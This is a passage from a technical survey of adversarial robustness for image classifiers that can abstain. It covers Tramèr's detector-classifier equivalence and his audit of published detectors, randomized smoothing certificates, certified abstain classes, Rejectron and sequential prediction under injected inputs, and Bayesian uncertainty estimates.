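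On the line, a classifier that switches from A to B at 5 withstands shifts below 5. With a search distance of 4.9, the detector built from it outputs A below 0.1, outputs B above 9.9, and rejects everything in between, so the detector withstands shifts up to 9.8. Some practical detectors use a rough version of this check and reject inputs when nearby inputs get different labels.

Unlike the other construction, this one reduces accuracy on clean images. The detector answers a clean image correctly only if the classifier withstands every attack on it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier that is right on 90% of clean images but robust on only 60% of them becomes a detector that is right on 60% of clean images.

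### What the theorem leaves open

The derived classifier is impractical because it has to search too many inputs. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values has up to nine possible settings, so the number of combinations can have more than 2,900 digits. A gradient method might be much faster than trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to find an input that the detector answers. The theorem therefore does not show that a good detector would yield a usable robust classifier.

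Tramèr argues that a robust but slow classifier would be very surprising, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Earlier work had proved that, on an artificial task with two overlapping clouds of points, robustness takes more training examples however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty lies in generalizing to new ones. Both constructions leave training unchanged and add computation only when an input arrives, so they need exactly as much data as the model they start from.

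Other researchers have provided some evidence to the contrary by constructing artificial tasks in which only a slow classifier can be robust. Tramèr replies that people recognize slightly altered photographs quickly, so robustly classifying natural images probably doesn't require a slow classifier. His reply is reasonable but not a proof, and he acknowledges that the question is open.

Because turning a detector into a classifier this way requires no extra training data, many limits proved for robust classifiers also apply to detectors, with the distance adjusted by a factor of two. One such limit is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on certain tasks. Proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not apply to detectors, since a detector might be fast even if the classifier built from it is slow.

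The proof also requires a true distance, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The step from x to z to w depends on this. Adversarial patches, such as a printed sticker in one part of a photograph, break this rule when an attack is measured by the area of its patch. Suppose one sticker covers 1% of an image in the top left corner, and another covers 1% in the bottom right. Each change is small, but a single patch covering both would have to span nearly the whole image. The theorem doesn't apply to such attacks, so rejecting patched images could be much easier than classifying them correctly.

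Abstention can help considerably against larger attacks, at least in principle, because it can double the distance at which a given robust accuracy holds. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers that Tramèr considered, as of 2021, had a robust accuracy of about 79% when the attacker could change each pixel value by 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. By the converse, an ideal detector built from the 59% classifier would keep that accuracy up to 20/255. The theorem does make it implausible that a detector could remain reliable at a given distance if classifiers already fail at half that distance.

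### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% of the best classifier. He compared the robust accuracy claimed for each of 14 detectors at ε with the best robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers at ε/2. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier better than any then available, and none of the papers mentioned achieving this.

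A CIFAR-10 detector that Miller and co-authors published in 2019 is a clear example. They measured attacks by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Their claims imply a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 75% at a distance of 2.9, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 13/255. By the theorem, this would mean that a slow classifier exists with at least 75% robust accuracy at half the distance, 1.45. The best existing classifier had 30% robust accuracy at that distance, and this figure is an upper estimate, so the true gap may be larger.

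Most papers did not report robust accuracy with rejection, so Tramèr calculated it from three error rates: the share of clean images that the classifier got wrong, the share of clean images that the detector wrongly rejected, and the share of attacks that the detector missed. He subtracted their sum from 100%. For another CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and co-authors, the rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a Euclidean distance of 4. The best classifier's robust accuracy was 10% at a distance of 2. Adding the rates may count some images twice, so the calculation may understate the robust accuracy that the papers' results imply.

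Raghuram and co-authors also tested their detector on handwritten digits with a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often just replace the digit with a different one. The paper's attack was adaptive, but it was evidently much weaker than the strongest possible attack. Most of the other papers tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Other researchers later designed attacks that broke many of these detectors, including one that relied on the uncertainty of a network with dropout.

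Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far superior to the state of the art, which is true of most but not all of them. One ImageNet detector's claim implied robust accuracy of at least 7%, when the best classifier reached 5%, and the dropout detector's claim implied at least 43%, against 36%. Gaps that small might come from ordinary progress. Passing the check also doesn't show that a claim is true. Two detectors passed only because their claims implied less than the best classifiers achieved at half the distance, such as 66% against 79%.

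The comparison depends on how good classifiers are, which changes over time. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 2017, and by 2021 the best classifier in the audit reached 59% against the larger budget of 10/255. Any improvement since then narrows the gaps. A classifier that reached 75% at a distance of 1.45 would make the claim by Miller and co-authors believable, but only an attack built to evade the detector, or a proof that no attack can evade it, would settle whether the claim is true.

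### Certificates from a vote over noisy copies

A certified guarantee does not depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing, because it is a proof that no attack within the budget can change a given answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtained such guarantees for networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs, which no other certified method had done at the time.

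Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, and classifies them all with an ordinary network. It then outputs the most common class. The noise added to each pixel value is Gaussian (normally distributed) with standard deviation σ. This noise is much larger than the attacks the method guards against, so the network has to train on noisy images to classify the copies well.

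If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the theorem about spheres. With noise of 0.5 and a vote share of at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.64. To give a sense of scale, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 1 could change one pixel value over its whole range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

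The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced the observed vote. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image. The network gives 90% of the cloud the winning class, and the attacker wants to move the cloud so that this share drops below half. Cohen and colleagues show that the network most vulnerable to a given move has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move, with all of the losing 10% on the far side. For a normal curve, such a boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5. The attacker has to move the centre to the boundary to tie the vote. Any other network with the same vote share would require at least as large a move. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

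The computer cannot examine every noisy copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample and abstains when the result is too close to call. Cohen and colleagues limited the chance of returning the wrong winner to 0.1%. Under that rule, a vote of 70 to 30 is decisive and 60 to 40 is not, but 6,000 to 4,000 is easily enough. On clean ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, their classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. It abstains when the sample is too small to identify the winner, whether or not the image looks suspicious.

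Certifying a radius takes far more copies than naming the winner. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. They certified 500 photographs and reported how many the classifier got right with a large enough radius:

| Euclidean budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
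| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate guarantees that the true winner of the vote stays the same within a certain radius, but not that the computer can identify that winner. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier will then abstain most of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

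Certificates also give a practical version of the converse theorem. A detector can try to certify that no nearby input has a different class, instead of searching for one, and reject the input when certification fails. Wong and Kolter (2017) had already described such a detector in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their method computes an outer bound on the activations a network's units could take when an attacker changes the input within the budget. It is guaranteed to flag every adversarial example, but it also flags some harmless inputs because the bound includes activations that no real input would produce.

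On ImageNet, the same idea turns a smoothed classifier that certifies 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 into a detector with 49% robust accuracy with rejection at 1.0, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. Without rejection, the certified accuracy at 1.0 is 37%. At 2.0, the figures are 37% with rejection and 19% without. But the detector answers only when it can certify a radius of half the budget, which lowers its accuracy on clean photographs. At a budget of 1.0, it would get 49% of them right, compared with 57% for a classifier that does not reject photographs it fails to certify. It would also need nearly two minutes per photograph on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used.

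### Networks with a certified abstain class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an abstain class to a network and trained it so that they could prove how it behaves under attack. They measured the distance between the original and altered images as the greatest change to any pixel value.

Their proofs rely on interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. If an attacker can put two inputs anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must produce a value between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this for each layer gives a range for every final score. The calculation is fast, but the ranges are often too wide. For example, if two units each copy the first input and a later unit subtracts one copy from the other,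 the true result is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer.

For an ordinary classifier, a certificate requires the right class to outscore every wrong class throughout the possible range. With an abstain class, the requirement is weaker:

for every reachable output and every wrong class k, either s(right class) ≥ s(k) or s(abstain) ≥ s(k)

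Either the right class or the abstain class must score higher than every wrong class. The training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards correct answers under the worst attack. The third rewards either the right class or abstention under the worst attack, whichever the network is closer to giving. Changing the weights of these parts shifts the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

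Tramèr compared the CIFAR-10 results with the best certified classifier that had no abstain class, and they closely match what his theorem predicts:

| Budget with rejection | Certified | Half that budget, without rejection | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

By the converse, the classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 can be turned into a slow detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. The network with an abstain class gets within two points of that and is fast enough to use. The classifier without an abstain class has 33% at 8/255, so abstention adds about four points.

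Tramèr takes the close match as support for the view that, with current techniques, robust classification is about twice as hard as robust detection in terms of distance, but the support is weaker than it looks. As he notes, extra computation can plausibly improve certificates, because one can always certify a robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. The theorem therefore gives no strong reason to expect fast certified detectors and fast certified classifiers to have matching results. The 37% may also be somewhat too high, because robust accuracy with rejection counts a rejected clean image as a failure, while the requirement above is satisfied even if the network abstains on the clean image.

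Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, tried several abstain classes instead of one. They illustrate the reason with points on a line, where a third are genuine and cluster around 0, and the rest are attacks that cluster around −10 and 10. A network without hidden layers gives each class a score that is a linear function of position. One abstain class can therefore outscore the genuine class on only one side of the genuine cluster, so it misses one of the attack clusters, and the lowest possible error rate is about 34%. Two abstain classes can cover one side each, which brings the error rate below 10%.

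But training does not always find that arrangement. If both abstain classes start on the same side, small adjustments may never move one of them across, and the network then gains nothing from having the second class. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. In a shallow CIFAR-10 network, going from one abstain class to four improved the results, but ten did worse than one. They solved the problem by penalizing any abstain class that contributes too little, and the network then performed about equally well with four to ten abstain classes.

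Adding a layer that merges several abstain signals into a single class could have the same effect as using separate abstain classes, but it would make the network harder to certify, because every additional layer widens the ranges that interval bound propagation computes. In experiments, the network with separate abstain classes did better.

Their results for deeper CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 were:

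| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, interval bounds | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| No abstain class, tighter bounds in training | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| One abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| Several abstain classes, interval bounds | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| Several abstain classes, tighter verifier | 43.3% | 42.5% |

Each training step that raised the certified figure also lowered clean accuracy a little. The last step raised the figure by changing only the verifier, the program that looks for a proof. Much of the apparent weakness of certified networks may therefore come from loose proofs.

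The 42.5% figure needs some caution because, elsewhere in the paper, Baharlouei and colleagues report that projected gradient descent succeeded against their method on 60.3% of images, leaving at most 39.7% secure. An attack cannot succeed where a valid certificate rules it out, so the two figures cannot both describe the same network under the same scoring. The clean accuracies differ slightly, which suggests the figures may come from separate training runs.

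The scoring problem is clear at 16/255, where their network certified 35.4% of images with interval bounds but classified only 33.8% of clean images correctly. It must therefore abstain on some of the certified images even without an attack. Under Tramèr's definition, its robust accuracy with rejection could not exceed 33.8%.

Training for certificates also makes all of these networks much less accurate. They classify fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the ordinary network Geifman and El-Yaniv used was wrong on only about 6.5%. Baharlouei and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training has so far been limited to small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

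### The cost on clean inputs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that a cleverer abstention rule cannot avoid this tradeoff if the classifier's decision boundary stays fixed. They consider two classes and let the classifier abstain in any region of the input space, chosen by any method. Like Laidlaw and Feizi, they count a rejection as an error on clean inputs but not on attacked ones. Whenever the abstention region grows, clean error rises and adversarial error falls.

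The proof consists mostly of counting errors. Suppose the rejection region expands to include 40 more clean inputs and 120 more attacked ones. The classifier had labeled 37 of the clean inputs correctly and 90 of the attacked inputs incorrectly. The 37 correct answers become rejections, which count as errors on clean inputs, while the other three were already errors. Among the attacked inputs, 90 errors disappear. Expanding the region always adds errors on clean inputs and removes errors on attacked ones, as long as the added part contains some clean inputs the classifier had labeled correctly and some attacked inputs it had labeled incorrectly.

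The result shows the direction of the tradeoff, but not how many clean answers are lost per attack prevented. In this example, losing 37 answers prevents 90 successful attacks, which might be an excellent tradeoff. Al Makdah and colleagues also derived a condition for the best rejection region when inputs are points on a line. A small expansion at any edge of the region should prevent the same number of successful attacks per clean input lost. If expanding at one edge prevented more, the designer could expand there and shrink the region elsewhere. In their worked example, a region chosen this way had a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one with the same clean error.

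They confirmed the trade-off on MNIST with four networks and a confidence threshold, though their attacks aimed only to cause errors, not to get past the threshold. The proof has a similar limitation because it treats the attacked inputs as fixed, so that a larger region catches more of them. An attacker who knows the region can choose a different altered image. Expanding the region gives such an attacker no new options, so adversarial error still cannot rise, but it may not fall.

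The linear classifier gave the wrong class 94% confidence, so raising the confidence threshold from 80% to 90% would reject more clean images without stopping the attack.

Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether moving the decision boundary and the abstain region together could improve the tradeoff. Baharlouei and colleagues trained certified networks that learn both at once, and their results suggest that it can. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the network with several abstain classes had a certified share of 35.4%, compared with 23.2% for the best network without any, and almost the same clean accuracy (33.8% against 33.9%). Part of the difference in certified share comes from counting clean abstentions as successes.

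## What can be proved when the attacker may submit any input

Attackers outside the laboratory do not have to stay within a perturbation budget. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who get explicit images past online filters by making conspicuous changes, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Without a budget, the attacker may submit any input that still has a correct class. Some guarantees hold even in this setting, but only for classifiers that can abstain.

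### Why a classifier that always answers has no guarantee

Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, and the correct class is "positive" inside one unknown interval and "negative" outside it. The training data are 1,000 labelled numbers between 0 and 10, all negative. An attacker then submits 1,000 numbers between 20 and 21. The training data fit equally well whether or not the unknown interval covers that stretch. If it does, a classifier that answers "negative" is wrong every time, and if it doesn't, a classifier that answers "positive" is wrong every time. Guessing at random gets about half wrong in either case, and more training data from between 0 and 10 would not help.

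Attacks that use inputs from inside the training region can be just as damaging. A classifier that errs on one ordinary input in 10,000 is excellent on average, but an attacker who finds such an input can submit it 1,000 times, and the classifier will be wrong every time.

One precaution is to answer only when every interval that fits the training data gives the same class. This works well if the training data include positives at 4 and 6 and the nearest negatives are at 3 and 7. The classifier then abstains between 3 and 4 and between 6 and 7, and answers correctly everywhere else. But when all the training data are negative, a tiny interval around any new input would also fit the data, so the classifier would abstain on every new input, including the ordinary ones.

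Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by using the unlabelled test inputs to decide what to reject. In the all-negative example, the classifier could reject any gap in the training data that contains more than 20 test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The true interval contains no training inputs, so it lies inside a single gap, and the classifier makes at most 20 mistakes. It would reject all the attacker's numbers between 20 and 21, because they fall in the same gap. Ordinary inputs rarely bunch together like this. If 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 ordinary test inputs come from the same source, the chance of 21 test inputs in a row with no training input among them is below one in a thousand.

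### Rejecting inputs on which consistent rules disagree

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea from intervals to any set of candidate rules, which learning theorists call a hypothesis class. The algorithm starts from n labelled training inputs. Nature draws n ordinary test inputs from the same source, and an attacker who knows the training data, the correct rule and the algorithm replaces as many of them as he likes. The correct rule must be one of the candidates. Rejectron then proceeds as follows:

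1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on the training data.
2. Among the candidate rules that agree with h on every training input, find the rule g that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share q of all the test inputs, reject every input on which g and h differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer whatever remains.

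Step 2 needs only ordinary training on an artificial data set that contains n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite label. The copies of any one training input outnumber the test inputs, so the rule with the fewest mistakes agrees with h on all the training data and contradicts it on as many test inputs as possible. Each round rejects more than a fraction q of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/q rounds.

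The limit on errors holds because the correct rule, which agrees with h on all the training data, is itself a candidate for g. If h were wrong on more than a share q of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron limits wrong rejections by never rejecting a training input. Ordinary test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so if the candidate rules are simple enough, a region that contains none of the n training inputs is unlikely to contain many ordinary test inputs.

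"Simple enough" has a precise meaning here. The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron keeps both the share of test inputs it answers wrongly and the share of the original ordinary inputs it would reject to at most

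q = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

For δ = 1%, the formula gives:

| VC dimension d | Training inputs, and as many test inputs | Limit q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 53.5% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The error limit is a share of all test inputs, rather than of the inputs the algorithm answers, so it does not limit selective risk. If an attacker replaces 95% of the inputs and the algorithm rejects all of those, at most 5% get answers, so an error limit of 7.6% allows every answer to be wrong. There is also no limit on how many altered inputs the algorithm rejects. Lowering q would reduce errors, but halving it roughly doubles the limit on wrong rejections.

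Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better for every class. For some classes, the combined rate of errors and wrong rejections must be at least on the order of √(d/n), whereas without an attacker the error rate falls in proportion to d/n. Cutting the combined rate to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many training inputs and a hundred times as many test inputs, compared with ten times as much data when there is no attacker.

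Rejectron rejects an input because two rules that fit the training data equally well disagree about it, and does not use confidence. This disagreement resembles the epistemic uncertainty that Gal and Smith studied, except that a single disagreeing rule can be enough for rejection. Tramèr's result that rejecting is nearly as hard as classifying within a budget does not rule out Rejectron's guarantee, because the result concerns a detector that must withstand every possible change, while Rejectron only has to handle the inputs submitted.

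In a small demonstration, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters, then picked test letters that it misclassified and put many copies of them in the test set. A method that decides what to reject without looking at the test set cannot detect the repetition. A variant of Rejectron that needs no labels to choose its rejections kept accuracy high and rejected mostly the repeated letters. In a second test, with capitals mixed in, it rejected mostly capitals.

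The theory also assumes that training finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally intractable for many simple classes of rules. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms in this setting that remain efficient as the number of input dimensions grows, for classes such as half-spaces. Half-spaces separate the two labels with a flat boundary and are much simpler than neural networks. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training labels and then filters the test inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron from single answers to sequences of actions.

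### A fixed price for abstaining

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to Chow's scoring, which penalizes every rejection, whereas Rejectron limits only wrong ones. The penalty is 1 for an error and a smaller amount, c, for a rejection. The paper's algorithm gives each test input a probability of rejection. Any rule that fits the training data could be the correct one, so the algorithm chooses the probabilities that minimize the largest average penalty across all such rules. The calculation needs only the training data and the unlabelled test inputs.

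With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

c × (share of inputs altered) + (2d × log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

To see why, suppose we knew which inputs the attacker altered and abstained on exactly those. The abstentions would add c times the altered share to the loss. On the ordinary inputs, every rule that fits the training data agrees with the trained classifier almost everywhere, so errors would add very little even under the worst rule. The algorithm minimizes the worst-case loss over all ways of abstaining, including this one, so its worst-case loss can be no higher. The correct rule is one of the rules considered, so the actual loss cannot exceed the worst case.

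For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the second term is 0.006. If each rejection counts as a loss of 0.1 and an attacker alters a tenth of the inputs, the total loss is at most 0.016. A classifier that always answers could lose 0.1 on the altered inputs alone. Rejectron's limits, measured in the same way, only guarantee a loss below about 0.094. The 0.016 bound is consistent with the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, which also counts ordinary inputs that the classifier would reject but that never appear in the attacked test set. Kalai and Kanade count only rejections that take place.

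The guarantee is weak against an attacker who makes tiny changes to every input. The share of inputs altered is then 100%, so the limit is slightly more than c, the loss from rejecting everything. Kalai and Kanade acknowledge that their algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, though the algorithms may at least abstain on them.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to answer each input before the next arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues studied this setting in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), using a stream of T inputs in which an attacker may replace any ordinary input with one of his own. The learning algorithm answers or abstains, then receives the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. Its penalty is the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs. Abstentions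 on injected inputs don't count, because otherwise an attacker could increase the penalty simply by injecting more.

The simplest example is an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, with every number above it positive and every number below it negative. The cut-off always lies between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. An attacker can keep submitting numbers from that gap, and an algorithm that has to answer may go on making mistakes for as long as the stream lasts. An algorithm that abstains inside the gap and answers outside it never makes a mistake.

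It also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. The nth ordinary input can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier ordinary input on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/n. Adding up these probabilities gives fewer than 30 wrong abstentions, on average, in a million rounds. Injected inputs don't raise this bound, because their labels are correct and so they can only narrow the gap.

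But for most classes, abstaining whenever consistent rules disagree leads to far too many abstentions, as it did for intervals. Goel and colleagues instead allow some mistakes, as long as the algorithm learns a lot from each one. They assume the algorithm is given the distribution of ordinary inputs. The algorithm measures the remaining uncertainty as the probability that the rules still consistent with the data can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way, where k starts at d and falls as it learns.

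For each new input, the algorithm calculates how much uncertainty would remain after either label. If both labels would leave at least 60% of the current uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave more, so a wrong answer removes at least 40%. Ordinary inputs seldom lead to abstention, and Goel and colleagues derive limits of d² log T expected mistakes and 6d wrong abstentions over T rounds. For d = 2 and a million rounds, that is about 55 mistakes and 12 wrong abstentions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) later reworked some of these proofs to correct inaccuracies, so the slow growth with T is more reliable than the exact constants.

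When the distribution is unknown, Goel and colleagues had algorithms only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and the number of errors grew roughly as √T. In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this growth is unavoidable for some classes of VC dimension 1.

The proof divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs come from a fresh set of 1,000 possibilities, only one of which is positive. One block, chosen at random, consists of ordinary inputs, and the attacker injects all the others, but the algorithm can't tell which block is ordinary. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was ordinary and the abstention counts as an error. If it answers before the positive input has turned up in that block, its best guess is "negative", which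 also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. In more than a third of the blocks, the positive input never turns up, so the expected number of errors is in the hundreds whatever the algorithm does. If the distribution were known, the algorithm could tell which block was ordinary.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) shows that for one class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force an algorithm to make either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected wrong abstentions over T rounds. With α = 1/4 and a million rounds, an algorithm with fewer than about one expected mistake must make at least about 15,800 expected wrong abstentions in the worst case. The cut-off example also has VC dimension 1 but needs fewer than 30 wrong abstentions, so VC dimension alone does not determine the number.

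The 2026 papers also extended the range of rules that an algorithm can learn without knowing the distribution. Edelman and Goel covered half-planes, which divide points in a plane by a straight line. Yu and Blanchard covered every class of finite VC dimension, provided that the attacker fixes his injections in advance. Against an attacker who adapts as the stream goes on, they covered some more structured classes, including linear classifiers with any number of dimensions, which Edelman and Goel had listed as an open problem for three or more. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors for the unknown distributions, and dependence on dimension in the last row, the combined errors are:

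| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Candidate rules | Combined errors | With T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | VC dimension 2 | at most 4 log T | 55 |
| Unknown | Hardest class of VC dimension 1 | about √T | 1,000 |
| Unknown | Half-planes | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Unknown | Linear classifiers, any dimension | at most T^(3/4) | 31,600 |

The factor omitted from the last row grows as p^4.67 for inputs made up of p numbers, and is about two billion when p = 100. At that size, the limit falls below the number of rounds only for streams longer than about 10³⁷ inputs. The algorithm may do far better than its proof guarantees, but for images the guarantee has no practical value. Nobody has shown whether an algorithm can learn every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive attacker without knowing the distribution.

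### Large movements in feature space

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) gives a result closer to neural networks. It concerns a network's features, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final scores. A tiny change to an image can move its features a long way, so the paper lets the attacker move them any distance, but only along a direction picked at random.

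Under these rules, every classifier that always answers has at least one vulnerable class. For almost every input of that class, the attacker succeeds with a probability of nearly one half. The proof uses a ball in feature space so large that all the ordinary data sit close to its centre. With two or more classes, at least one fills no more than half of the ball. If the attacker starts from an input of that class and moves a suitable distance in a random direction, they reach a point in the ball that is about as likely as not to belong to another class. Changing the boundary to protect one class makes another vulnerable.

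Allowing abstention changes this completely. Balcan and colleagues' classifier finds the nearest training example in feature space and answers with its class if the distance is below a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains. The attacker now has to land within τ of a training example from another class, and a random line through a high-dimensional space almost always misses such small targets. With m training examples, D dimensions and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the attacker's chance of success is at most

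m × (Kτ/r)^(D−1)

where K is a fixed constant and τ has to be small relative to r. If Kτ/r is one half, then 50,000 training examples in 100 dimensions give a chance below 10⁻²⁴.

A small τ also makes the classifier reject more clean inputs, so the method needs features that keep each class tightly grouped and well away from the others. Balcan and colleagues report high robust accuracy with few abstentions on features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. But the theorem is seriously limited by its assumption that the attacker moves the features in a random direction. They acknowledge that an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction always succeeds, and white-box attacks on real networks use the gradient to choose a damaging direction. The theorem therefore proves that abstention is necessary against an attacker restricted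 to a random direction, but does not show that it is sufficient against the more usual white-box attacker.

### How far the assumptions are from a deep image classifier

The requirement for simple candidate rules is the furthest from being met. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, which often runs to millions. With a VC dimension of one million and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Rejectron's limit on the error rate exceeds 2,500%, so it guarantees nothing. Large networks can also fit almost any labels, so step 2 could find a network that agrees with h on every training image and disagrees with it on every new one. Rejectron would then reject the entire test set, except for exact copies of training images.

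The assumption that one candidate rule is correct is also quite unrealistic for photographs. Fitting the training images perfectly is not enough, because the rule must also be right on the attacker's inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and wrong rejections below the order of √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%.

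Whether test inputs can be collected into a batch depends on the application. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an offensive-image filter could run once a day over everything uploaded and flag its rejections for inspection, even if it had to classify each image immediately. A self-driving car cannot wait for a batch. The stream algorithms don't need one, but they need the correct label after every answer. Yu and Blanchard showed that these algorithms can work without labels for rejected inputs. But a system that passes its rejections to a person gets labels for those inputs and often none for the inputs it answers, because nobody checks the answers.

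Image classifiers come closest to meeting the last assumption, that labels are correct and follow the same rule in training and in use, because a doctored photograph of a panda still shows a panda. But real training sets contain some wrong labels, and a single one could make the cut-off algorithm permanently rule out the true cut-off. Heinzler extended that algorithm to labels that are wrong at random, but only for cut-offs on a line. The rule can also change after training, such as when a new law redefines which images are illegal.

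## Experiments with Bayesian and dropout uncertainty, and their re-tests

Rejectron rejects an input when two rules that fit the training data equally well disagree about it. Nobody can search every parameter setting of a deep network for such disagreements, but a Bayesian neural network samples some of the settings that fit the data. If the sampled networks agree on ordinary images and disagree on attacked ones, rejecting inputs with high disagreement could catch attacks that a threshold on softmax confidence misses. Gal and Smith proved that this works under ideal conditions. Experiments in 2017 and 2018 suggested that it also works on real networks, but those results held up poorly under stronger attacks and a check of the code.

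### Measuring disagreement

Bayesian training starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's parameters before any data come in. It then weights each setting of the parameters by how well that setting explains the training data. The result is the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

Here w stands for all the parameters and D for the training data. To classify an image, the program draws several settings from the posterior, runs the image through each of the resulting networks and averages their probabilities. Computing the exact posterior of a deep network is infeasible, so the experiments use approximations:

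- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes a long walk through the possible settings and visits each region about as often as its posterior probability warrants. Researchers call it the gold standard because it approaches the true posterior if it runs for long enough. In practice it copes only with networks of up to a few hundred thousand parameters.
- Variational inference replaces the posterior with something simpler, often a separate normal curve for each parameter, and trains the centre and width of every curve. It works on large networks.
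- Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. If they leave it on afterwards, the network gives a slightly different answer on every run, and the spread of the answers serves as a cheap estimate of Bayesian uncertainty.

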